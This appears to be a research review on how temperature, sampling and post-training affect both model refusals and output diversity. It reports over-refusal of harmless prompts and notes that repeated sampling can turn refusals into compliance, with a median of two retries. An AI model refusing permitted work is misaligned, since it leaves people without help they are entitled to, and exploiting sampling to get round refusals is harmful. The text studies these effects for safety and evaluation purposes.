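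Weidmann and colleagues did not measure harm, and XTC could either leave a refusal in place or remove it. If one refusal opening has a probability of 99%, no other token reaches the threshold and XTC does nothing. If the probabilities are 85% for a refusal and 15% for compliance, XTC removes the refusal every time it is applied. Weidmann and colleagues warn that XTC can hurt instruction following where safety is critical.

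### Why temperature cannot tell good tokens from bad ones

The temperature formula takes only probabilities as input, so it treats two equally probable tokens alike, whatever they mean. It could still separate good tokens from bad ones if the good ones were always more probable. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good tokens are always more probable. It counted a token as valid if the model could continue from it to a grammatical, relevant and sensible response.

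After Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B began a story with "In", the researchers forced it to continue with low-ranked tokens. A compressed version of the model scored each story out of 10. The 208th-ranked token produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7. The 507th produced a story that opened "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", and the 42,273rd produced one that began "In cartoons". Both scored 10. Any rank cutoff that keeps the 507th token also keeps the 208th. The paper calls this mixing of valid and invalid tokens a failure of *order calibration*.

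A second failure, of *shape calibration*, can occur even when every valid token ranks above every invalid one. Models tend to put most of their probability on the few highest-ranked valid tokens and very little on the rest. For example, when repeatedly asked to name a random city, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always answered "Valparaíso, Chile".

A simplified case shows why temperature can't fix this. Suppose each token's probability is a fixed fraction q of the probability of the token ranked above it, and only the first two tokens are valid. Then the first token has probability 1 − q, the second has q(1 − q), and all the invalid tokens together have q².

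| q | First valid token | Second valid token | All invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |

Changing the temperature changes only q. If a user sets it to hold the invalid tokens to 1 in 10,000, the second valid token will hardly ever appear. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, for distributions of this shape, diversity across a response shrinks exponentially with the number of points at which the model has a real choice. As the permitted chance of an invalid response approaches zero, the effective number of valid responses falls to at most 1/2^m of the total, where m is the number of such points, or about one in a thousand when m is ten.

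This proof that variety and reliability conflict applies only to models whose probabilities fall off in this way and to users who adjust only the temperature. A distribution that gave each valid token 50% and the others nothing would be perfectly varied and perfectly reliable. No temperature setting turns the original distribution into this one, but a method that recognises valid tokens by some other sign might. An idealised version, which used the judge's labels to allow only valid tokens in the first two steps, produced responses with a mean pairwise distance of 0.40. Min-p and top-k reached at most 0.29 and 0.33, respectively, while keeping at least 80% of responses valid. The scores varied a good deal between tests, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

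"Invalid" here means ungrammatical, irrelevant or wrong, and harmful text is often none of these. Safety training pushes harmful openings down the ranking, so rank might separate them from harmless ones better than it separates invalid tokens from valid ones. The experiments don't test this. The point about the formula certainly still applies. If a harmful token and an unusual but harmless one have the same probability, no temperature can favour one over the other.

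### Steady averages and unsteady prompts

Safety benchmarks usually report an average. For example, in *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave 56 models the same 440 unsafe requests, mostly at a temperature of 0.7, and reported the share each model fulfilled. They cautioned that one fixed setting may not fully capture a model's safety. An average can also stay the same while responses to individual prompts change.

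Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently models respond to individual harmful requests. Four models each responded to 876 requests five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
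|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

Higher temperatures made the outcomes less stable. Yet the share of responses that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%). Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to be useful, which is plausible because the experiment used no truncation.

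The two findings are compatible because one counts requests and the other counts responses. Suppose each attempt at a request has a 4.2% chance of getting a label other than that request's usual one. Over five attempts, about 19% of requests (1 − 0.958^5) would get a different label at least once, even though more than 95% of responses would get the usual one. Changes can also cancel out. If 50 requests move from refusal to compliance and 50 others move the opposite way, the average stays the same.

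Many of the label changes were also less serious than a switch from refusal to full compliance. Across their 20 responses, 24.9% of requests received more than one label. That figure drops to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Of the 112 in the set, 89% received the same label on fewer than 16 of their 20 responses, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Reciting song lyrics is much less serious than the rare catastrophic outputs people worry about, and responses seem to vary most when it is debatable whether complying would do harm.

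Larsen also estimates that someone who keeps repeating a request needs a median of two attempts to get full compliance. This median covers only the 454 combinations of model and request, out of 3,504, in which at least one of the 20 responses complied. The experiment gives no estimate for the other 87%.

### Why outcomes vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so in principle the same prompt always produces the same text. In Larsen's experiment, however, Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

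The probable cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many requests together, and how it groups them can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, the small difference in totals can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different text, and the two responses may end up very different.

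The judge also adds variation, because it sometimes labels identical texts differently. Llama gave five identical responses to 643 requests, and Qwen 2.5 to 154. The judge's labels for those identical responses differed on 1 request for Llama and 9 for Qwen 2.5. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5's label changed on 81 of the 876 requests, including those 9. If the judge were equally inconsistent across all 876, it would account for about 51 of the 81 changes. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two of 45. Some of the instability at temperature 0 therefore comes from the models' responses, but for Qwen 2.5 the judge could account for more than half of it.

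### Keeping refusals at high temperature

Howard and colleagues asked whether a model could sample at a temperature of 2 and still refuse the prompts it refuses under greedy decoding. They tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks. The models should refuse 1,300 and answer the other 1,350. Each model responded to each prompt once with greedy decoding and ten times at each of three temperatures, with a limit of 128 tokens per response. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each response was a refusal.

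At temperature 2, the models still gave a coherent refusal to 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. The rate ranged by model and benchmark from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on one set of prompts to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on another. But over ten tries per prompt, the models gave at least one coherent answer to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1 the range was 3.2% to 17.2%, so part of the loss comes from sampling itself rather than the unusually high temperature.

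Much of the added randomness changed the wording of the refusals. When Qwen2.5-7B's temperature was raised from 1 to 2, the share of its refusals of harmful requests that began with a stock phrase fell from 75.8% to 51.1%. The share of its responses that coherently answered the harmful request rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

The researchers' remedy is a gate that checks what the model would do under greedy decoding before it samples:

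1. The software processes the prompt and stores the result, so that it can return to this point without repeating the work.
2. It starts to write a greedy response, one token at a time, and after each token compares the text with a list of the model's usual refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry".
3. As soon as the text no longer matches the start of any refusal on the list, the software discards the draft and samples a new response from the prompt at high temperature.
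4. If the draft goes on matching, the software finishes it greedily and returns the refusal.

With the gate, the models kept 98.3% of their greedy refusals at temperature 2. For prompts that the model doesn't refuse, the draft usually ends within a few tokens, so the gate adds 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time. Writing a full greedy response first would nearly double that time. A short draft is enough because refusals are so uniform. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals of harmful prompts in one benchmark, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". A variant of the gate skips the draft when the model's internal state after reading the prompt already makes the outcome clear, and it adds at most 0.5% to the median response time.

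The gate preserves the variety of nearly all other responses. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the models didn't refuse under greedy decoding still went to ordinary high-temperature sampling. Because the software discards the draft, the output distribution for those prompts is exactly what it would have been without the gate. Two existing prompt classifiers protected about as many refusals but were much less selective. On one benchmark, they applied greedy decoding to between 40% and 77% of the prompts that a model would have answered. The gate thus shows that a system can restrict variety on only the prompts that need it, as long as the model's greedy refusals identify those prompts correctly.

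The gate preserves mistaken refusals along with justified ones. Of the 1,313 prompts that Gemma-4-E2B refused under greedy decoding, 228 were harmless. Sampling sometimes produces an answer to such a prompt, but the gate prevents this. Compared with direct sampling, the gate lowered the models' answer rate on harmless prompts by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points. It also misses refusals that open in an unusual way, such as by changing the subject or objecting to the premise, and it does nothing about harmful requests that the model grants under greedy decoding.

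### Harmful samples after a harmless greedy response

The gate lets a prompt through if the greedy response isn't a refusal, but a response sampled at high temperature might be harmful even when the greedy one isn't. Howard and colleagues therefore had the panel check the temperature 2 samples for the prompts that each model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. Between 0.72% and 1.40% were harmful, depending on the model, which they describe as a low risk.

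Whether a harmful response rate of 0.72% to 1.4% is low depends on the number of responses. At these rates, a million responses to similar prompts would include 7,200 to 14,000 harmful ones. That would be far too many if the harm were serious, but the figures don't distinguish a rude joke from instructions for a weapon.

Some of these responses may not have been harmful. Human readers agreed with the panel on 45 of 50 responses, but this comparison checked only the labels for refusal, not those for harm. A majority vote removes many individual errors, but perhaps not enough. If each of the three judges wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses, independently of the others, at least two would flag the same harmless response 0.73% of the time, which is as high as the lowest rate in the study. If the judges tended to make the same mistakes, false alarms would be more common.

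The comparison also can't show how much of the harm comes from the high temperature. The researchers selected only prompts with a harmless greedy response, so the starting rate was zero and any harmful sample counted as an increase. Some of those prompts would have produced harmful responses at temperature 1 too, but the paper gives figures only for temperature 2. The measure also leaves out possible improvements, where a prompt with a harmful greedy response produces harmless samples.

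The prompts are very different from what people usually ask a chatbot. About half of the full set are harmful requests, and one of the benchmarks, XSTest, checks whether models wrongly refuse safe prompts. Of the 1,540 prompts that Llama 3.1 did not refuse under greedy decoding, 279 were requests it should have refused. A greedy response to one of those might well have been harmless only by chance. The rate would probably be much lower for ordinary requests, such as those for recipes and cover letters. However, the 128-token limit lowers the measured rate, since a response that turned harmful later would have counted as harmless.

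### What greedy decoding leaves in place

A developer could use greedy decoding to remove the randomness that can turn a refusal into compliance. Each prompt then has one outcome, apart from the small numerical variations described above. A well-trained model still refuses most harmful requests, but not all. In the largest of the three benchmarks that Howard and colleagues used, the seven models refused between 73.7% and 88.3% of the harmful requests under greedy decoding. Some of the other responses may have been harmless, but where one was harmful, sending the same request again would normally produce the same result.

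Greedy decoding can guarantee a harmful response that sampling would produce only some of the time. Suppose three of a model's possible first tokens lead to a refusal, each with a probability of 20%, and one leads to a harmful response, with a probability of 40%. At temperature 1, the model refuses 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which leads to the harmful response, so the model never refuses.

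Lowering the temperature therefore reduces harm on some prompts and increases it on others. In a set of 1,000 prompts, each with one harmless and one harmful opening, the harmful opening might have a probability of 1 in 10,000 for 990 prompts and 60% for the other ten.

| Temperature | Average chance of a harmful opening |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00% |
| 0.5 | 0.69% |
| 1 | 0.61% |
| 2 | 1.53% |

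Greedy decoding has the second-highest rate of harm of these four settings. At temperature 2, most of the harm comes from the 990 prompts that are nearly safe at temperature 1, while at the lower settings almost all of it comes from the other ten. The temperature with the lowest rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Without those ten prompts, greedy decoding would eliminate harm completely, but a developer would first have to know that there were no prompts like them. With them, greedy decoding gives the harmful response to every user who sends one of the ten.

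## How much variety does training remove, and is safety the cause?

Temperature can only flatten or sharpen the probabilities a model learned in training. If training has put nearly all the probability on one kind of answer, a higher temperature mostly rewords that answer. Comparisons of models before and after post-training show that it can remove much of the variety in meaning, more than 60% in one model family. Post-training teaches a model many things besides safety, so these comparisons alone can't show whether safety training, which is often suspected, is the cause.

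### Three stages of post-training

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses from people or from other models known as *teachers*. This training makes those responses more probable. Next, *preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, to train the model to favour the better one. A common method is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. In the third stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

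Developers mix safety training into the other stages of training. They can include refusals among the demonstrations, mark a refusal as the better of two responses, or reward the model for refusing. Comparing stages can therefore show when variety disappears, but not whether the safety examples caused the loss.

### One family of models, stage by stage

The most detailed comparison is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The researchers tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. Each version had 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks included summaries, maths, programming, stories and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 responses to every prompt from each version, at a temperature of 0.6. Their main measure of diversity was the mean pairwise distance between the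 responses' embeddings, which tracks differences in meaning.

All 13 versions descend from one base model. The "Think" line learned from about 2.3 million demonstrations, by just two teachers, to reason in writing before it answers. The "Instruct" line answers directly and learned from a wider mix of sources. Both lines then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. Six "RL-Zero" versions received only reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

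| Line | Demonstrations | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line started from the Think model that had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, rather than from the base model itself. Training on new demonstrations raised that figure to 62%, so training on demonstrations can add variety as well as remove it. Preference training then removed most of the gain, and the two lines finished at nearly the same level.

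After training, the responses varied less in meaning. Their Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct responses, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The variety of word sequences stayed the same or rose, so the trained models were expressing much the same content in many different wordings.

The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety partly because they still made its mistakes. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first try, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

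In other families, the size of the loss varies widely. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions and measured the share of questions for which all ten fell into a single cluster. Post-training raised that share from 1.0% to 28.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The share was 5.5% for a small Llama 3 assistant and 0.5% for Tulu 3, another assistant built on Llama. For Zephyr, it rose from zero to 1.5% after training on demonstrations and to 4.0% after DPO, so Liu attributes the loss to preference training. In Olmo's Think line, nearly all the loss came before preference training, which suggests that neither stage is always the main cause.

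### Wrong answers and right ones

Some of the lost variety had no value because it came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 responses and then among only the correct ones. They divided the drop among correct responses by the drop among all responses to get the share of the loss that they call genuine narrowing.

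Suppose the average distance among all responses falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and among correct responses from 0.20 to 0.10. These drops are 0.20 and 0.10, so half of the lost diversity is genuine narrowing among correct responses, and the other half comes from the disappearance of wrong answers.

| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83.4% |
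| Maths (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The contrast between IFEval and MBPP is probably due to how many different correct answers each allows. An IFEval prompt sets a requirement that a program can check, such as a rule about format, and many different texts can satisfy it. If a trained model writes only one kind of text, valid alternatives have been lost. A short programming problem has fewer correct solutions that differ in meaning, and many possible incorrect ones.

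Even the loss of wrong answers has a drawback, because it can make repeated sampling less useful. One way to improve accuracy is to sample 16 answers and take the most common, which works only if the errors differ from one another. On the school maths problems, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4, though the Think model was still far more accurate.

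### Better stories, less variety

The base model's outputs varied most in creative writing. Given a story prompt, it produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, while the final Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, another language model, preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of paired comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept essentially all of the base model's variety, but their stories won only about half of their comparisons.

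The two results are compatible because the judge saw only one story from each model at a time, so it could assess how well made a story was but not how closely the model's next fifteen would resemble it. Post-training helps a user who wants one bedtime story, but it may not help an editor who wants sixteen submissions.

The editor may also have lost less variety than the base model's 6.9 suggests. Base models often wander off task, and a digression counts as variety just as a new plot does. Stories have no answer key, so the researchers couldn't separate failures from useful variety as they did for maths. Using a judge to discard failed stories before measuring diversity would give a fairer comparison.

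### Where the choices disappear

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, looked for the loss inside the response, at the level of single tokens. Their measure, the *branching factor*, is the effective number of next tokens the model is choosing between:

B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole response, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and N is its length in tokens. The branching factor would be 4 if the model always chose among four equally likely tokens, and 1 if it always had only one possible token.

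In Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the assistants' branching factors were between a fifth and a half of the base models'. The gap was widest at the start of the response, where the branching factor could fall from 12 in the base model to 1.2 in the assistant. Branching factors multiply across tokens, so if those figures held for the first five tokens, the base model would effectively have about 250,000 possible openings and the assistant between two and three.

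The first words of a reply matter most because all the later ones depend on them. Yang and colleagues found that a base model's branching factor drops quickly if it is given the opening of a typical assistant's reply, such as "Sure". They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model toward predictable replies that the base model could already produce. Because "Sure" introduces an answer rather than a refusal, at least some of the narrowing can occur without safety training.

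Like the diversity scores, the branching factor can't show whether rare harmful outputs are gone. The researchers used top-p sampling at 0.9 and calculated entropy only from the tokens that remained, so the measurement excludes the least probable tokens.

### Do all the models write alike?

The best-known evidence that models' answers lack variety comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and had each model answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your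 Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this study's evidence. When they compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, between 20% and 32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two or three times as often. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

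The responses are still strikingly concentrated when read directly instead of compared by their embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them involved a river. But 36 other images still appeared, though most were rare, and changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety.

These studies describe finished models, so they can't show how much of the sameness came from post-training. Two companies' models might give similar answers because they were trained on the same web pages, or because one was trained on text the other generated. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

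### Models with too much variety

Whether a model has lost variety also depends on what it is compared with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people instead of with base models. It uses the *collision probability*, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical or, for longer responses, their average similarity. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by that of people. An R above 1 means that the model's responses are more alike than people's, and an R below 1 means that they are more varied.

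If people split evenly between two answers, two people chosen at random agree half the time. If a model gives one of those answers 90% of the time, two of its responses match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so R is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64. If the people split 90 to 10 and the model split evenly, R would be 0.5 / 0.82 = 0.61.

The researchers tested four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families. On survey questions, three of the four repeated themselves too much, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs varied more than human-written ones, which is called *over-dispersion*. Some of this extra variety may have been error, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code.

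Further training on human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below. The paper also proves that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from people's. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. Training that imitates a varied source closely enough must therefore reproduce its variety. But a model can match people's variety without matching their opinions. If it gives one of two possible answers 10% of the time and people give that answer 90% of the time, the ratio is still 1.

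The result is evidence that demonstrations don't always narrow a model's outputs. Like the recovery of Olmo's Instruct line, it suggests that the effect depends heavily on which responses the model learns from.

### Safety and diversity measured together

Few experiments measure both harm and diversity in the same models. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) measured both for four training methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started with an early Llama model trained on demonstrations of ordinary tasks, with no safety examples. They then used each method to train a separate copy on a mixture of ordinary and safety data.

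DPO learns directly from pairs of responses. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, first trains a *reward model* on the pairs and then trains the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. KTO needs only single responses marked as good or bad, and ORPO combines preference training with further training to imitate the better responses.

The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful requests at temperature 1. The first set of requests came from the same source as the safety training data, and the other two came from elsewhere. The last column is the average of the published embedding distances over four sets of ordinary prompts.

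| Training | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | Diversity on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% | 0.282 |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.264 |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 0.279 |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 0.240 |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 0.289 |

The safest models did not have the least varied outputs. DPO cut harmful answers to the BeaverTails requests from 58.1% to 11.0% and lost about 6% of the starting model's diversity. PPO was nearly as safe and lost about 1%. KTO lost the most diversity, about 15%, and was clearly less safe than either. More than half of KTO's loss came from one set of prompts, on which two other measures of diversity rose slightly. Janiak and colleagues write that every method except ORPO reduced diversity, but in their figures PPO raised it on two of the four prompt sets.

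Increasing variety through sampling also did not bring back many harmful answers. Raising DPO's temperature from 0.1 to 1 more than tripled its diversity on ordinary prompts in the main test set, from 0.069 to 0.246. Its rate of harmful answers to the familiar requests fell from 1.9% to 1.5%.

DPO's 6% loss of variety is the combined effect of the safety examples, the ordinary examples and the method itself. The safety examples can't have removed more than 6% unless the ordinary examples or the method added variety. That is much less than the losses of more than 60% in Olmo 3, though the models, methods and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison.

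The experiment used one small model from 2023, which had already been trained on demonstrations before the comparison began. That training may have narrowed its outputs. The harm rates were also far above those that matter for tail risk, so the results can't rule out that reducing DPO's rate from 1.5% to one in a million would remove more variety than the first improvement did.

### Other suspects

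Some of the lost diversity has nothing to do with safety, because rewards for working code or correct answers can narrow a model's outputs on their own. One RL-Zero version of Olmo 3, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and rewarded for working code, kept 88% of the base model's diversity, compared with 99% for a version rewarded for following instructions. The Instruct line lost more than a third of the base model's variety on school maths during reinforcement learning alone, when the rewards were for answers a program could check.

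Karouzos and colleagues favour a shortage of teacher models as the explanation for the Think line's sharp drop in diversity. Two teachers with related training tend to write similar responses, so a model that imitates them learns a narrow style. The Instruct line recovered some diversity when it was trained on a wider set of sources, which fits this account. But its demonstrations also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the written reasoning. Both lines also ended with similar diversity, so using more teachers may delay the loss without reducing the total.

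Training on preference data can make a model's outputs less varied because the data reflects raters' tastes. Skobelev and colleagues cite 2025 research by Zhang and colleagues, which found that raters tend to choose the response to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. If people prefer familiar phrasing, training on their choices will make familiar responses still more common, and even a perfect record of those choices would contain the bias.

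Reward models can make this worse. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many responses and found that reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well when people considered the responses about equally good. The reward model may still score one of these responses higher, and training then pushes the language model towards it.

The chat format may also reduce variety. *The Price of Format*, a 2025 paper by Yun and colleagues cited by Karouzos and colleagues, attributes some of the collapse to *chat templates*, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The effect of "Sure" on a base model is consistent with this, since both the word and the template signal that an assistant is about to speak.

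The Olmo study tested the effect of written reasoning on diversity by making the Think models answer without it. This restored no diversity in school maths but did in summaries, although the study concludes that it restored none on any task. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, but quality fell sharply, so much of the regained variety may have been bad writing.

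### How much can safety training explain?

Safety training could reduce variety directly, by removing harmful responses, or indirectly, by changing how the model answers harmless prompts. The direct effect on ordinary prompts must be small, because rare responses hardly change a diversity score. Even if one response in 100 were harmful, removing those responses would change the mean pairwise distance by at most about 0.02, whereas in Olmo 3 that distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12. If safety training caused much of that drop, it did so by changing harmless responses.

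On sensitive prompts the direct effect can be much larger, because a refusal replaces every answer the model might have given. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about culture and found that base models hardly ever refused, while many assistants refused the most sensitive questions more often than milder ones. When models did answer the sensitive questions, their accuracy scores averaged about 0.66 after post-training, compared with 0.48 for base models. The paper takes this as a sign that the model still has the knowledge but withholds it. Selection could explain part of the increase, since a model that declines the questions it would have got wrong will score better on the rest. Like the Olmo study, this one compares stages of training, so it can't separate the effect of safety examples from that of other training at the same stage.

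To isolate the cause, a study would need to give two models the same post-training except for the safety examples, then compare their diversity on harmless prompts. None of these studies did that, although others may have. Two experiments came close. *SafeEvo* (2026) further trained three existing models on safety data alone, using either refusals or pairs of safer and less safe responses. It then checked their accuracy and whether they wrongly refused harmless requests. Sampling each model 16 times on ordinary prompts, before and after this training, would also have tested diversity with little extra work.

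*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two even more closely matched versions of a model. They had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same post-training data, but one learned to refuse harmful requests and the other learned to give as much safe help as it could. Because both had safety training, a difference in their diversity would show the effect of the style of that training. Isolating the effect of safety training itself would require a third version without any.

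That third version would need other examples in place of the missing safety examples, and the choice could affect the result. Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, and training on any large set of near-identical responses might narrow a model's output, whatever they say. Replacing the refusals with varied answers to ordinary questions would change both the content of the examples and how repetitive they are. To tell whether the content of refusals matters or only their sameness, the researchers would also need a version trained on equally repetitive harmless responses, such as messages thanking customers for their orders.

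## Can training remove harmful outputs without narrowing the rest?

A matched experiment would show how much variety today's safety training removes, but a better method might remove less. Ideally, training would delete the harmful responses to a prompt and keep the harmless ones in the same proportions to each other. This is mathematically possible for any prompt that has some harmless responses, and when harmful responses are rare, it barely changes the output distribution. But standard reward training usually has a different target distribution, and real networks often fail to match their target.

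### Deleting only the harmful responses

*Conditioning* sets the probability of every harmful response to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one again. If a prompt has harm probability e, the harmless responses have a total probability of 1 − e, so each one's new probability is

new p(y) = p(y) / (1 − e).

A developer with a perfect judge could remove harmful responses without any training. The software would draw a response and, if the judge labelled it harmful, discard it and draw again. The probability of every harmless response would rise by the same factor, so a response that was three times as likely as another would remain so.

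To calculate how far this moves the distribution in KL divergence, divide each response's new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over responses drawn from the new distribution. With conditioning the ratio is always 1/(1 − e), so the average is

KL = −ln(1 − e).

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, of all distributions free of harmful responses, the closest to the original is the original conditioned on the response being harmless. Any alternative diverges from the original by as much as this conditioned distribution does, plus the alternative's own divergence from the conditioned distribution.

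| Harm probability | Growth of each harmless response | KL cost | Average draws per accepted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0001 times | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |
| 0.99 | 100 times | 4.6 | 100 |

When the probability of harm is 0.0001, conditioning on harmlessness changes the outputs too little for anyone to notice in a few thousand samples. When someone asks a base model for weapon instructions, the probability might be 0.99, and conditioning then replaces nearly all the responses. If half of the remaining 1% is gibberish, conditioning raises the share of gibberish from 0.5% to 50%. Conditioning can preserve harmless variety but can't create any, so for such prompts a developer would want to teach the model better responses.

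Conditioning shows that safety and variety need not conflict, as long as the variety people want consists of harmless responses and the judge can tell which responses are harmless. Real judges make mistakes, which weakens this conclusion considerably.

### The target of reward training

Developers more often use reinforcement learning with a *KL penalty*, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. If R(y) is the reward for response y, π is the distribution being trained and π_ref is the reference distribution, training maximises

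average R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by β and combining the two terms into one logarithm gives the average, over responses from π, of

ln[π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / π(y)].

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all responses. The average then equals ln Z minus the KL divergence between π and the distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

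Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to compare pairs of responses. Z cancels, which leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β).

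Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses. Two are harmless, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and one is harmful, with a reward of 0. The developer lowers β until the harmful response is rare enough.

| Harmful response, compared with the best | β | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.8 | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | 0.217 | 71.0% | 28.3% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 times rarer | 0.109 | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0.009% |
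| 1 million times rarer | 0.072 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0.00009% |
| 1 billion times rarer | 0.048 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.0000001% |

Making the harmful response a million times less likely than the best one also makes the other harmless response about 16 times less likely than the best one. This is because the reward gap between the two harmless responses is a fifth of the gap between the best and harmful responses, and the fifth root of a million is about 16. If both harmless responses had a reward of 1.0, each would stay at about 50% in every row.

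The loss of variety in this example comes from using β to control harm. The developer could instead leave β at 1 and lower the harmful response's reward to about −12.8. That response would again be a million times rarer than the best one, but the two harmless responses would have probabilities of 55% and 45%. A large, separate penalty for harm reduces variety much less than sharpening the whole distribution does, if the penalty falls only on harmful responses.

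GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β as low as 0.001, a setting they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. They conclude that a model can lose its variety because training succeeded at the task developers gave it.

They also count equal rewards as a problem, because a good response that was rare before training stays rare. Papers use *mode collapse* in different senses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse, since every response keeps a probability above zero. But a response with a probability of 10^−43 adds nothing to the variety that users see. The same result means that this kind of training cannot completely eliminate a harmful response, even in theory.

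### Unpopular and dangerous responses

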